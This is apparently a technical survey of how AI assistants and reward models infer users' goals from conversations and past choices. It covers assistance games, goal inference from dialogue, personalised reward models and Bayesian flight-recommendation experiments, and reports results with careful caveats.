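The guides in this experiment were trying to be informative. An *assistance game* is a formal model of this kind of cooperation, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). At each step the person and the robot both act and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and the person's goal θ. Only the person observes θ, but both know how likely each possible goal was at the start. Because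 they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot the goal and the robot has a reason to learn it, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes that people choose whatever is best for them at the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that in an assistance game, a person may accept a lower reward now because their action gives the robot useful information. A user with a contract who would slightly prefer the summary might ask for the negotiating plan instead, to show the assistant what kind of draft to write next.

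Finding the best strategies for both players is equivalent to solving a planning problem with one decision maker who cannot observe everything. At first this was practical only for tiny examples, because the problem grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed an exponential factor from the computation. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated person did teach, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's actions as teaching.

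Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues apply similar reasoning to spoken instructions. People often give an ambiguous instruction and expect their actions or goals to make the meaning clear. The researchers' assistant treats the person as a cooperative planner communicating part of a joint plan, and it infers the goal from both words and actions.

Assuming that people are teaching is risky when they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person, who takes the pavement. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching will always take the grass to show that it is allowed. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, a robot that assumes no teaching lowers the probability that grass is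 allowed from a half to a third, while one that assumes teaching lowers it to zero. Zero is far too strong a conclusion if the person was just going somewhere.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. They compare four pairings in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff:

1. A teaching person does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with a literal robot, because the first robot has the right model of the person.
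2. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person, because the teaching is designed for that robot.
3. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot now has the right model.

It follows that wrongly expecting teaching can never turn out better than wrongly failing to expect it.

They then tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, each either safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own route, and others also earned them for what a learner would gain from watching. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with participants who were trying to teach, but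 the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the robot that expects teaching more than it hurts the literal one. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

Sumers and colleagues did benefit from inferring the speaker's purpose. One likely reason is that an instruction and a description look different, while a route across coloured tiles looks much the same whatever the walker intends. If so, language has an advantage over choices here because it can show what the speaker was trying to do by speaking.

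Even so, wrong assumptions about how people speak add up over a conversation, as wrong assumptions about approval do. Suppose the booking site lists flights by airline, so travellers who want the $400 flight call it "the JetBlue flight" whatever their goal. The listener above would still count each request as evidence for J, and after five requests would put the odds of J at 69 to 1.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

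In FlightPref, every possible goal is a set of eight numbers. An assistant in an open conversation has no list of possible goals, and the user may add to their goal as they talk. Someone who asks for cake ingredients may later explain that the cake is for twelve people and must not contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. These games replace the single fixed goal θ of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow and shrink during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

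Nobody can compute the exact posterior over everything a person might want, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user has implied but not stated. In one version of the method, the model then compares pairs of these sets and judges which is more likely given the dialogue. The more likely set gets two points toward its count of wins, and the other gets two toward its count of losses. If both seem likely, both get a win, and if both seem unlikely, both get a loss.

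GOOD acts on a set of goals once its estimated win rate is high and certain enough. The estimate is (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2), where each win or loss counts as two points, and the default threshold is 85%. Three straight wins are enough, since they give 7/8, or 87.5%. A set that has lost once needs eight wins. The method discards sets that keep losing, and the assistant can ask the user about sets that are still in doubt.

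A candidate's win rate depends on which other candidates are in the list, so it is not a posterior probability. Ma and colleagues do not claim that their method converges on the right answer. But the candidates and their scores are in plain language, so a user or an engineer can read what the assistant has inferred and correct it.

An earlier version of the method, in Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, was closer to Bayes' rule. A language model played a person with each candidate goal, and the program measured how probable the user's words were in that role. One candidate was an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model played a person with no stated goal. Suppose the other candidates are "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user asks for something refreshing. Those words are most probable from the person with no stated goal, so the program looks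 for new candidates. This partly solves the problem of a list in which no candidate fits.

Ma and colleagues tested both versions of GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks in a simulated home. They compared the later version with an agent that had the full conversation but kept no list of goals, and with another that had only a summary. At least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both on the final task, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The differences were smaller for groceries, where many baskets would have satisfied the same user, than for household tasks, where few sequences of actions would do. This is modest support, since the researchers tried several configurations of GOOD but only one of each rival. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, but the scoring penalised any agent that did not display its reasoning about goals.

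Human raters saw no significant improvement in the earlier version over an agent with the full dialogue, for either groceries or household tasks. A language model did score the goal list higher for groceries. A capable model that has the whole conversation may already do much of this inference without writing it down.

The users in these tests were language models too. Each played a character from a written profile, such as Zoe, a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. Simulated users make it easy to run many conversations, and the experimenter knows each user's true goal. But they probably talk the way language models predict people talk, so these tests are unlikely to expose the assistant's mistaken assumptions about how people speak.

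A separate test by Ma and colleagues shows that success depends heavily on including the right candidate. The test used 30 multiple-choice questions and treated the possible answers as goals. When the list was certain to include the correct answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate succeeded about 60% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison succeeded only 33% of the time, no better than the other methods. Most of these failures probably occurred because the correct answer was never on the list, since pairwise comparison always found it when it was.

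The "Unspecified Goal" option may help detect when the true goal is missing from the list, but its reliability is unknown. In a similar test of the earlier version, adding the option reduced accuracy only from 94.4% to 93.2%. The correct answer was always on the list in that test, so the result shows that the option does little harm, but not that it detects a missing goal.

### Turning a conversation into rules

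A list of current goals helps with the current task, but some of what a user says will also apply to later requests. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which turns a conversation into a short list of rules. The assistant starts with examples of the requests it will face, without the right answers. A language model looks for features on which the options differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about those for which it can't yet determine the user's preference. It then writes the rules and uses them for each new request.

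In one conversation, a user asked to choose between healthy and indulgent snacks answered, "I'm on a diet, but I do like sweet, so fruit beats chips." Choosing fruit over chips could have meant either a diet or a sweet tooth, but the sentence reveals both. Condensing answers into rules can also lose information. The same user asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR wrote a rule to avoid it after lunch.

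CLIPR can revise its rules when its accuracy drops unexpectedly. It asks the user a question and drafts new rules, but adopts them only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the requests it has handled since the last revision. When simulated users gave deliberately misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions. The check requires the user to say, after each decision, whether it was right and, if not, which option they wanted.

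Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE, an earlier method that also asks open-ended questions but then works directly from the transcript. The figures below are the percentages of decisions that matched the user's preferences:

| Test | Rules (CLIPR) | Transcript (GATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen requests, simulated users | 83.3 | 64.0 |
| Tidying objects away, simulated users | 47.8 | 33.8 |
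| Fetching objects, simulated users | 67.1 | 60.3 |
| New kitchen dataset, familiar requests, simulated users | 94.6 | 100.0 |
| New kitchen dataset, unfamiliar requests, simulated users | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| New kitchen dataset, familiar requests, 30 people | 84.0 | 69.5 |
| New kitchen dataset, unfamiliar requests, 30 people | 87.3 | 85.3 |

Rules usually did better than the transcript, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing rules, because CLIPR could also ask further questions after making mistakes, which may account for some of its advantage. On familiar requests in the new kitchen dataset, the transcript was enough for perfect accuracy with simulated users but not with people. Real answers may be harder to interpret, but the people also answered fewer initial questions.

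The rules have practical advantages even where accuracy is similar. Users can read them, and 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences. Many rules that one language model wrote also worked when another model used them. But the method assumes that preferences stay the same, and its revisions are meant to correct misunderstandings rather than follow changes of mind.

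### When the words fit several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann's result, that behaviour alone cannot reveal the goals of someone who may be irrational, still applies when some of the behaviour is speech. The forum post *Large language models can provide normative assumptions* recounts the computer scientist Stuart Russell's objection that it would be ridiculous to suggest Garry Kasparov was trying and failing to lose when he won a 1997 chess game against the computer Deep Blue. The post agrees, but on the basis of what we know about champions and prize money, not the moves. It proposes language models as a source of this kind of background knowledge.

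In Bayesian terms, some of that knowledge belongs in the model of how people speak and some in the prior. The prior strongly affects the result in the JetBlue example. Few people like high prices for their own sake, so suppose that J has a prior probability of 95% instead of 50%. The booking alone then leaves J at 95%, and the words "the JetBlue flight" raise it only to 98%. If the traveller had asked for "the expensive flight" instead, J would still be at 89%, so a traveller who does want expensive flights would have to say so more than once.

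FlightPref does not test whether an assistant has a sensible prior. Lin and colleagues drew the users' weights at random and gave the model a matching prior, in which users were equally likely to prefer cheap or expensive flights. They suggest that future work use people's real preferences and a more natural prior.

If a user's words are equally likely under each goal, they leave the prior unchanged, as approval of the contract summary does. Suppose that 80% of the users who ask for an explanation of the clause in the same words want to decide whether to sign, and the rest want to negotiate. An assistant that then drafts acceptances for all of them will fail every user who wants to negotiate, or one in five.

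## What do reward models gain from conditioning on a user's history?

If an assistant sees only the request, its best guess is to draft an acceptance for everyone who asks about the clause in the same words. A standard reward model has the same limitation because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. Researchers have tried to remove this limitation by *conditioning* the reward model on the user's history, which means adding that history, or something inferred from it, to the inputs. The model can then score the same draft high for one user and low for another.

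### An average over the remaining goals

Suppose engineers train a reward model to predict users' ratings, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. Let x be the prompt, y the response, h the history, R the user's rating and s the model's score. For any given inputs, the expected penalty is

E[(R − s)² | x, y, h] = Var(R | x, y, h) + (E[R | x, y, h] − s)²

The first term is the spread of ratings among users with the same prompt, response and history, and the model can't change it. The second is smallest when s is the average of those ratings. If users with goal g give ratings that average r(x, y; g), whatever their history, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model the score will be

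s(x, y, h) = Σ P(g | x, h) r(x, y; g)

where the sum runs over the possible goals. The model therefore learns the average reward over the goals that are still possible, weighted by the posterior. A model without the history learns the same average with P(g | x) as the weights.

Suppose users rate drafts out of ten. Users with goal A (deciding whether to sign) rate an acceptance 9 and a counter-offer 3, and users with goal B (preparing to negotiate) do the reverse. The two goals are equally likely at first, and users react to the signing reply and the summary with the same probabilities as before.

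| History | Probability of A | Score for the acceptance | Score for the counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the signing reply | 0.75 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Disapproved of the signing reply | 0.125 | 3.75 | 8.25 |
| Approved the summary | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

The first two histories lead to opposite rankings, and the third leaves a tie. A model without the history would score both drafts 6 for every user. Adding the history cuts the average squared error from 9 to 5.6 among users who reacted to the signing reply, but leaves it at 9 among users who reacted to the summary. In general, the reduction equals the variance of the conditioned scores across histories, so conditioning reduces the error only when different histories lead to different scores.

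A tied score does not show why the responses are tied. A vague letter that every user rates 6 would get the same score as the acceptance in the last row, although the acceptance will delight half of these users and annoy the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A history with no evidence about formality would leave those two responses nearly tied.

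Most reward models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. When such a model is conditioned on a user's history, it reproduces the average choices of users who share that history, so pooling comparisons can still distort the results within each group.

### Contexts written in words

The simplest way to condition a reward model is to write the relevant information into its input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into working out the context and judging the responses given that context. Let Δ be the true difference in reward between two responses, Δ_z the difference in context z, and P(z) the probability of that context. Hats mark the model's estimates. Then

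|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ P(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |P(z) − P̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging responses when the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. In the contract example, the acceptance scores 6 higher than the counter-offer under A and 6 lower under B. Suppose a model predicts these differences correctly but gives A a probability of 0.5 when the history supports 0.75. It then predicts an overall difference of 0 instead of 3. The first sum is 0 and the second is 6 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.25 = 3, so the whole error comes from inferring the context.

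Detailed contexts make responses easier to judge but are harder to infer. At the extreme, if the context were "the preferred response is the counter-offer", judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as the original problem.

To test the judging step alone, Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better draft covers vitamins and the dish's history if the essay is for a nutrition class, but sales if it is for a business competition. Because every pair of responses appears with both preferences, models without the context can only guess, and all of them scored about 50%. When given a sentence stating the relevant criterion, existing models were right 68% to 93% of the time, and a model the researchers trained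 on such examples was right 98.5% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the models were given a description of the user's situation instead, with existing models scoring 63% to 81% and the trained model 96.2%.

Models can also ignore the context they are given. The reward model UltraRM agreed with people's ordinary preferences in 77.1% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). When Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to reward bad responses, it still agreed in 71.9%. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed far less than half the time.

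In a further experiment, they tested inference as well. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the comparisons as five invented users would have done, then wrote a profile of each user from a few of the labelled comparisons. The researchers' trained model used these profiles to predict the remaining labels:

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
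| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

For one user, the model without a profile was right only 31% of the time, so its default assumptions mostly contradicted this user's preferences. A profile inferred from two comparisons raised accuracy to 56%, and one inferred from 32 raised it to 76%. An inferred profile can predict choices nearly as well as the true one, though two profiles can predict similar choices and still describe different people. Using GPT-4 Turbo both to apply the true profiles and to infer the new ones probably also raised accuracy.

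The people who judge responses need context too. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. The researchers supplied it as invented follow-up questions and answers, such as whether someone asking if coffee is good for them has high blood pressure. When both the human evaluators and the models being tested had this context, agreement among the evaluators rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, although only the largest increase was statistically significant.

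Context also changed which model human evaluators preferred. Without it, they preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. They preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when both they and the models had context. Giving context only to the evaluators left Gemini ahead by 51% to 41%, so for these evaluators the reversal depended on how the models adapted their answers. An engineer who collects comparisons without context may therefore train a reward model on judgments the same evaluators would not have made if they had known the user's situation.

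### A hidden vector for each user

A reward model can also represent a user by a vector, a list of numbers that it infers from a few past comparisons. Nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, an encoder network turns the comparisons into a probability distribution over possible vectors. A decoder network then scores a response using the prompt, the response and a vector drawn from that distribution.

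This design can fail through *posterior collapse*, in which the decoder learns to ignore the user vector. VPL's training objective rewards accurate predictions and penalises the encoder when a user's distribution differs from a fixed standard one. The encoder can avoid the penalty completely by producing the standard distribution for every user. If the prompt and response are enough to predict most choices, doing so reduces accuracy only slightly. The model then still takes a history as input, but it predicts the same preferences for everyone, as an ordinary reward model does.

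In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) identify this problem in VPL and propose Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) to fix it. For each user, they create a fictitious opposite who makes the reverse choice in every comparison, and train the encoder to give the two users opposite average vectors. An encoder that produces the same vector for everyone can't do this. SPL also allows more complicated distributions of vectors and adjusts how strongly the vector affects the score.

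They tested SPL on simulated users. In the *Pets* data, users choose between descriptions of animals. The other datasets use responses that GPT-4 had scored on several criteria, and each simulated user always chooses by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives accuracy in predicting choices, in per cent, for the larger of two models:

| Simulated users | No user information | VPL | SPL |
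|---|---|---|---|
| *Pets*, two types | 60.7 | 75.3 | 100.0 |
| Two criteria | 62.6 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| Four criteria | 57.4 | 57.1 | 62.2 |

With four criteria, VPL collapsed at every penalty strength that Kim and Kim tried. With two criteria and the settings in the table, it did not collapse, and 91% of the numbers in its vector varied between users. But it predicted choices no better than the model without user information, so a vector that differs between users may still be useless. Even SPL gained only about one point in this two-criteria test, perhaps because the more helpful response is often also the more honest one.

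There is some evidence that SPL recovers what users want. Its encoder never received the users' types, but when Kim and Kim plotted the vectors, each type of user formed a clearly separate cluster. SPL could therefore sort users by the criterion behind their choices, at least when every user had exactly one of a few criteria. The vectors are unlabeled, so an engineer would need other evidence to learn that one cluster meant "honesty". With only two to four comparisons per user, SPL's advantage over a model without user information shrank to 1.2 points.

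### Written descriptions and scoring criteria

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the user in words instead of a vector. A language model reads three of the user's past comparisons and writes a description of the user suited to the current request. It then derives weighted scoring criteria and scores each response against them. A user who values brevity when asking for directions can therefore get different criteria when asking about free will. In training, the model first imitates worked examples, then receives rewards for scoring the user's chosen response higher and for covering criteria that the user stated or a language model suggested for them.

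The test data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena and 720 participants in PRISM, a study in which people from many countries rated responses on personal values and controversial subjects. The most relevant baseline here is a reward model trained on the same kind of comparisons without any information about the user:

| Accuracy in predicting choices (%) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user information, 8 billion parameters | 67.2 | 63.3 |
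| P-GenRM, 8 billion parameters | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| No user information, 70 billion parameters | 71.1 | 63.4 |
| P-GenRM, 70 billion parameters | 73.4 | 66.2 |

The Chatbot Arena figures each have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the gain there isn't clear for either model size. Averaging 16 descriptions of the user with scores based on eight similar users raised the smaller P-GenRM to 75.9% and 68.1%. Three earlier personalised reward models, including VPL, scored only 57% to 58% on both datasets, well below the model without user information. A user's history can therefore make predictions worse if the method uses it badly. The strongest earlier method, SynthesizeMe, gives the reward model a written description of the user. Across the two datasets and two model sizes, it beat the model without user information in three of four cases, by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

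Some of P-GenRM's gain may come from reasoning in writing before it scores, which the baseline doesn't do and which could help even with no information about the user. But the amount of history also mattered. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM scored 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four.

These experiments test how well models predict ratings and choices, not whether they recover users' goals. PRISM participants also stated what they wanted from an AI system, which allows a rough check on how much a correct description could help. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model predict participants' choices in a sample of the comparisons, with and without this information. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user and 64.2% with the user's own instructions for the AI. Accuracy reached 66.2% when o3 also had the user's stated weights for qualities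 such as factuality and a description it had inferred from past choices. People's own statements therefore did little to improve predictions of their choices. Either o3 did not use the statements well, or participants' choices depended mostly on things the statements left out.

A description should also add less as the current conversation provides more evidence, since both may point to the same goal. *UXBench Pro* (2026) found this pattern with user profiles. Evaluators preferred responses that used the profile in 50% of cases with no earlier dialogue, but in only 40% after four or more turns.

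### An intent inferred from the prompt

A-IPO, which Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, developed, infers the user's intent from the current prompt and adds it to the reward. It uses no conversation history. A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions and a program retrieves relevant facts from Wikipedia. A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts the intent, I. The new reward is

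r′(x, y, I) = r(x, y, I) + λ sim(y, I)

where sim measures how similar the response is to the intent and λ sets how much this counts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the extra term changes the log odds of preferring one response to another by λ times the difference in their similarity to I.

Wang and colleagues prove that adding this term increases the probability of the user's preferred response whenever that response is more similar to the inferred intent than the alternative is. If the inferred intent is wrong, the term still favors the response more similar to it. For example, if two drafts are tied without the term, λ is 2, and the acceptance is more similar to goal A by 0.5, then a model that infers A prefers the acceptance with probability 73%. This helps users with goal A but makes the model favor the wrong draft for users with goal B.

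The A-IPO experiments used two small, older language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. They compared A-IPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, and GDPO, which also models the beliefs of different groups. On a new dataset of cultural and community preferences, A-IPO's win rate with GPT-2 Large was 68.1%, compared with 61.8% for GDPO and 58.6% for DPO. With Pythia, the figures were 41.6%, 38.9% and 31.9%. Replacing the inferred intent with a fixed average reduced A-IPO's win rate with GPT-2 Large to 58.4%, so inferring an intent for each prompt accounted for most of the gain.

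Of the methods here, A-IPO has the evaluation that comes closest to testing the goal itself, because its data include labelled intents. With GPT-2 Large, A-IPO scored 92.2 and DPO 84.4 on a measure of how faithfully responses express the intended goal. But the prompts had to contain clues to those intents. In one example, the question is which drink most likely caused "Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease", and A-IPO is supposed to infer a cultural background from the wording. The name is weak evidence about any particular person, and Wang and colleagues warn that wrong inferences could amplify stereotypes. If two users type the same words with different goals, A-IPO must infer the same intent for both.

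### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Most of these methods need users to compare responses, which people seldom do when they want help with something. Corrections such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation" are more common, and they indicate what was wrong with the reply. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these corrections to personalise an assistant without a reward model or further training.

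For each past conversation, the program records the language model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) during its first reply and again during a reply written after the user's corrections. The difference between them is a vector that represents how the reply changed. Some of this change is specific to the conversation's topic, but averaging the vectors over many conversations should cancel those parts and leave the changes that the user keeps asking for. When the user sends a new request, the program adds a small multiple of the average vector to the model's activations.

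The researchers tested UPSHIFT on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with the assistant. Another language model, which had the user's profile, then compared replies on new topics. The comparisons were scored as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. With the best settings, UPSHIFT raised the rating from 1,364 to 1,605 on one model and from 1,342 to 1,592 on a larger one. Each gain corresponds to beating the unmodified assistant about 80% of the time.

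Much of this gain may not be specific to the user. When the researchers compared each user's own vector with vectors from other users, the user's own vector scored only 32 to 105 points higher, equivalent to winning 55% to 65% of the time. This comparison covered just five users, but it suggests that many of the corrections would have improved the replies for almost anyone.

The main test could not show whether UPSHIFT recovered a user's goal. The LinkedIn profiles listed jobs and education but no preferences about responses, so the language models invented those preferences, and there was no true answer to compare with the vector. In a separate test on conversations where the user's preference was known, UPSHIFT increased how often the model identified it from 78.4% to 83.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector cannot represent a preference that depends on the situation.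 For example, the contract user might want short explanations but a long, detailed counter-offer.

### Past comparisons on which the goals agreed

A conditioned reward model also fails when the history contains only choices that users with either goal would have made (the last row of the contract table). This can happen even if the model uses the history perfectly.

The *Pets* data show how easily a history can fail to reveal a user's type. Both types of user like birds best and rabbits least, and they disagree only about dogs and cats, so they choose the same animal in five of the six possible pairs. If past comparisons were drawn at random from the six pairs, a history of three comparisons would miss the one informative pair 58% of the time, and a history of ten would miss it 16% of the time. SPL's perfect score on this test means that the histories must have included the choice between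 dogs and cats. A real user's history might not include an informative choice, because it contains only the comparisons the user happened to be offered.

A reward model's scores may barely change when a user's history is added, either because the model ignores the history or because the history contains too little evidence of the user's preferences. One way to distinguish these failures is to give the model an artificial history with a choice that clearly favors one possible preference over another, then reverse that choice. If the scores still don't change, the model is ignoring the history, and more training may fix it. If they do change, the real histories probably contain too little evidence, and users need to be asked different questions.

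Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) did something similar with whole datasets in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using PRISM and Community Alignment, which also records who made each choice. Their reward model represents each response by 4,096 numbers and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Each user's weights are shared weights plus a personal adjustment, so the researchers could delete the adjustments and see what was lost.

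On Community Alignment, the model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model it started from, but all the gain came from the shared weights, because deleting the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, since the typical user had made 225 comparisons and the result was the same for users with more than 250. For new users, an adjustment learned from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

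The method found personal preferences when the researchers had planted them. On artificial data, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices 40 points more accurately than another user's weights. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%, so PRISM had enough comparisons per user to reveal a strong preference of that form. Eldagla and colleagues caution that weaker preferences, or ones of a different form, could still be present.

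P-GenRM did gain from history on PRISM, but this is compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues used a version of the dataset filtered for users whose choices looked easy to personalise. Their method can also apply different criteria to different requests, whereas Eldagla and colleagues gave each user one fixed set of weights. The unfiltered data suggest that less of a typical user's behaviour is personal than the filtered data imply.

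### Testing with someone else's history

A common check on personalisation is to replace a user's history with another user's and see how much accuracy falls. P-GenRM appears to pass a version of this check. When it left out scores based on the user's own history and used only those based on similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM.

The drop in such a test can be misleading, because another person's history is usually about other subjects. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a task where a language model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. Replacing those six with a random user's articles lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. But a model given the user's own articles was only 2.3 points more accurate than one trained with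 no history, so most of the drop came from supplying misleading articles rather than removing useful ones. Using the category labels of the six articles without their text reproduced 86% of the drop.

The advantage was even smaller for users who had not appeared in training. Their own history improved accuracy by 0.65 points over a similar user's history, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. Romanova and colleagues recommend testing on new users and comparing the results with those from similar users' histories and from a model trained without history. The problem applies to any history that reveals the user's usual subjects, although sorting news is different from predicting preferences. A reward model could learn that someone often asks about contracts without learning whether they sign them. UPSHIFT's comparison between users is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers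 chose conversation topics at random for every user.

A reward model that captures individual preferences may still fail to produce a personalised assistant. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studied a language model that recommends products and learns from the scores of a separate program trained on users' purchasing patterns. When the scoring program ranked beauty products itself, 3,407 different products came first for at least one user. Its top ten contained the right product 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a single ranking shared by everyone. But the language model trained on those scores recommended a much narrower range of products, because it had learned to recommend items that scored well for any user. An assistant can similarly get steady approval by giving everyone the summary.

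## How well do language models infer goals from a conversation?

A language model that serves as an assistant has the conversation in its input, so it can use the history without a separate reward model or user profile. To do so well, it has to infer from the earlier turns what the user wants, then apply that in its reply. Most tests score only the reply, so a low score may mean either that the model didn't infer the goal or that it inferred the goal but didn't act on it.

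### Five rounds of flight recommendations

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) adapts the flight-booking task of Lin and colleagues so that the assistant learns only from the user's choices, not from descriptions. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. As in the original task, the user's weight for each feature takes one of five values. After each recommendation, the simulated user reveals their choice, which is always the flight with the highest reward. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to every feature, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

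A user's choice usually fits many possible preferences. A user who picks a fast, expensive flight with no stops may care about any of those three features.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built the Bayesian Assistant, a program that reasons by Bayes' rule. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have picked a different flight and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores highest on the average weights of the remaining users.

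After each round, the researchers tested the models and the Bayesian Assistant on 100 new sets of flights without revealing the answers. For people, they counted the recommendations made during the rounds themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations, for which random guessing would score 33%:

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
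| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People (with 48 of the simulated users) | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models improved little after the first round. Llama 3 70B improved the most, but it needed five rounds to become as accurate as the Bayesian Assistant was after one.

The Bayesian Assistant's error rate shows how much of the error comes from the data. It was wrong 19% of the time because five choices often fit several possible users. Alex Tamkin and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2022 study of task ambiguity, where the examples could fit more than one task. Their Bayesian oracle performs at chance until an example separates the tasks, so a language model can't be expected to do better than guess before then.

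The flight data distinguished the users, but the models made little use of it. Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, 30 rounds instead of five, and it did no better. They also picked sets of flights for which the user's choice would reveal the most about their preferences. The Bayesian Assistant became almost perfect on these, while Gemma's accuracy did not improve. Asking Gemma to reason step by step didn't help either. All of these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how much their training would help larger models or newer ones that learn to reason in words.

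### Inferring a goal and acting on it

In this task, a model may judge the user's preferences correctly and still recommend the wrong flight. To check for this, Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated which flight best fit those ratings. For Gemma, the calculated recommendations were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for its direct recommendations, and the two methods agreed in only 46% of cases. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the calculated recommendations were right 57% of the time, compared with 51% for the direct ones.

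In another test, Gemma received a description of the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences. This left Gemma little to infer, but its recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

So the results in the table above reflect two weaknesses combined. Gemma's ratings led to far fewer correct recommendations than the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs did, which suggests that Gemma inferred the user's weights poorly. Gemma was also bad at picking a flight when it had the weights. More rounds of choices can't fix this second weakness, which may come from having to trade off four features at once.

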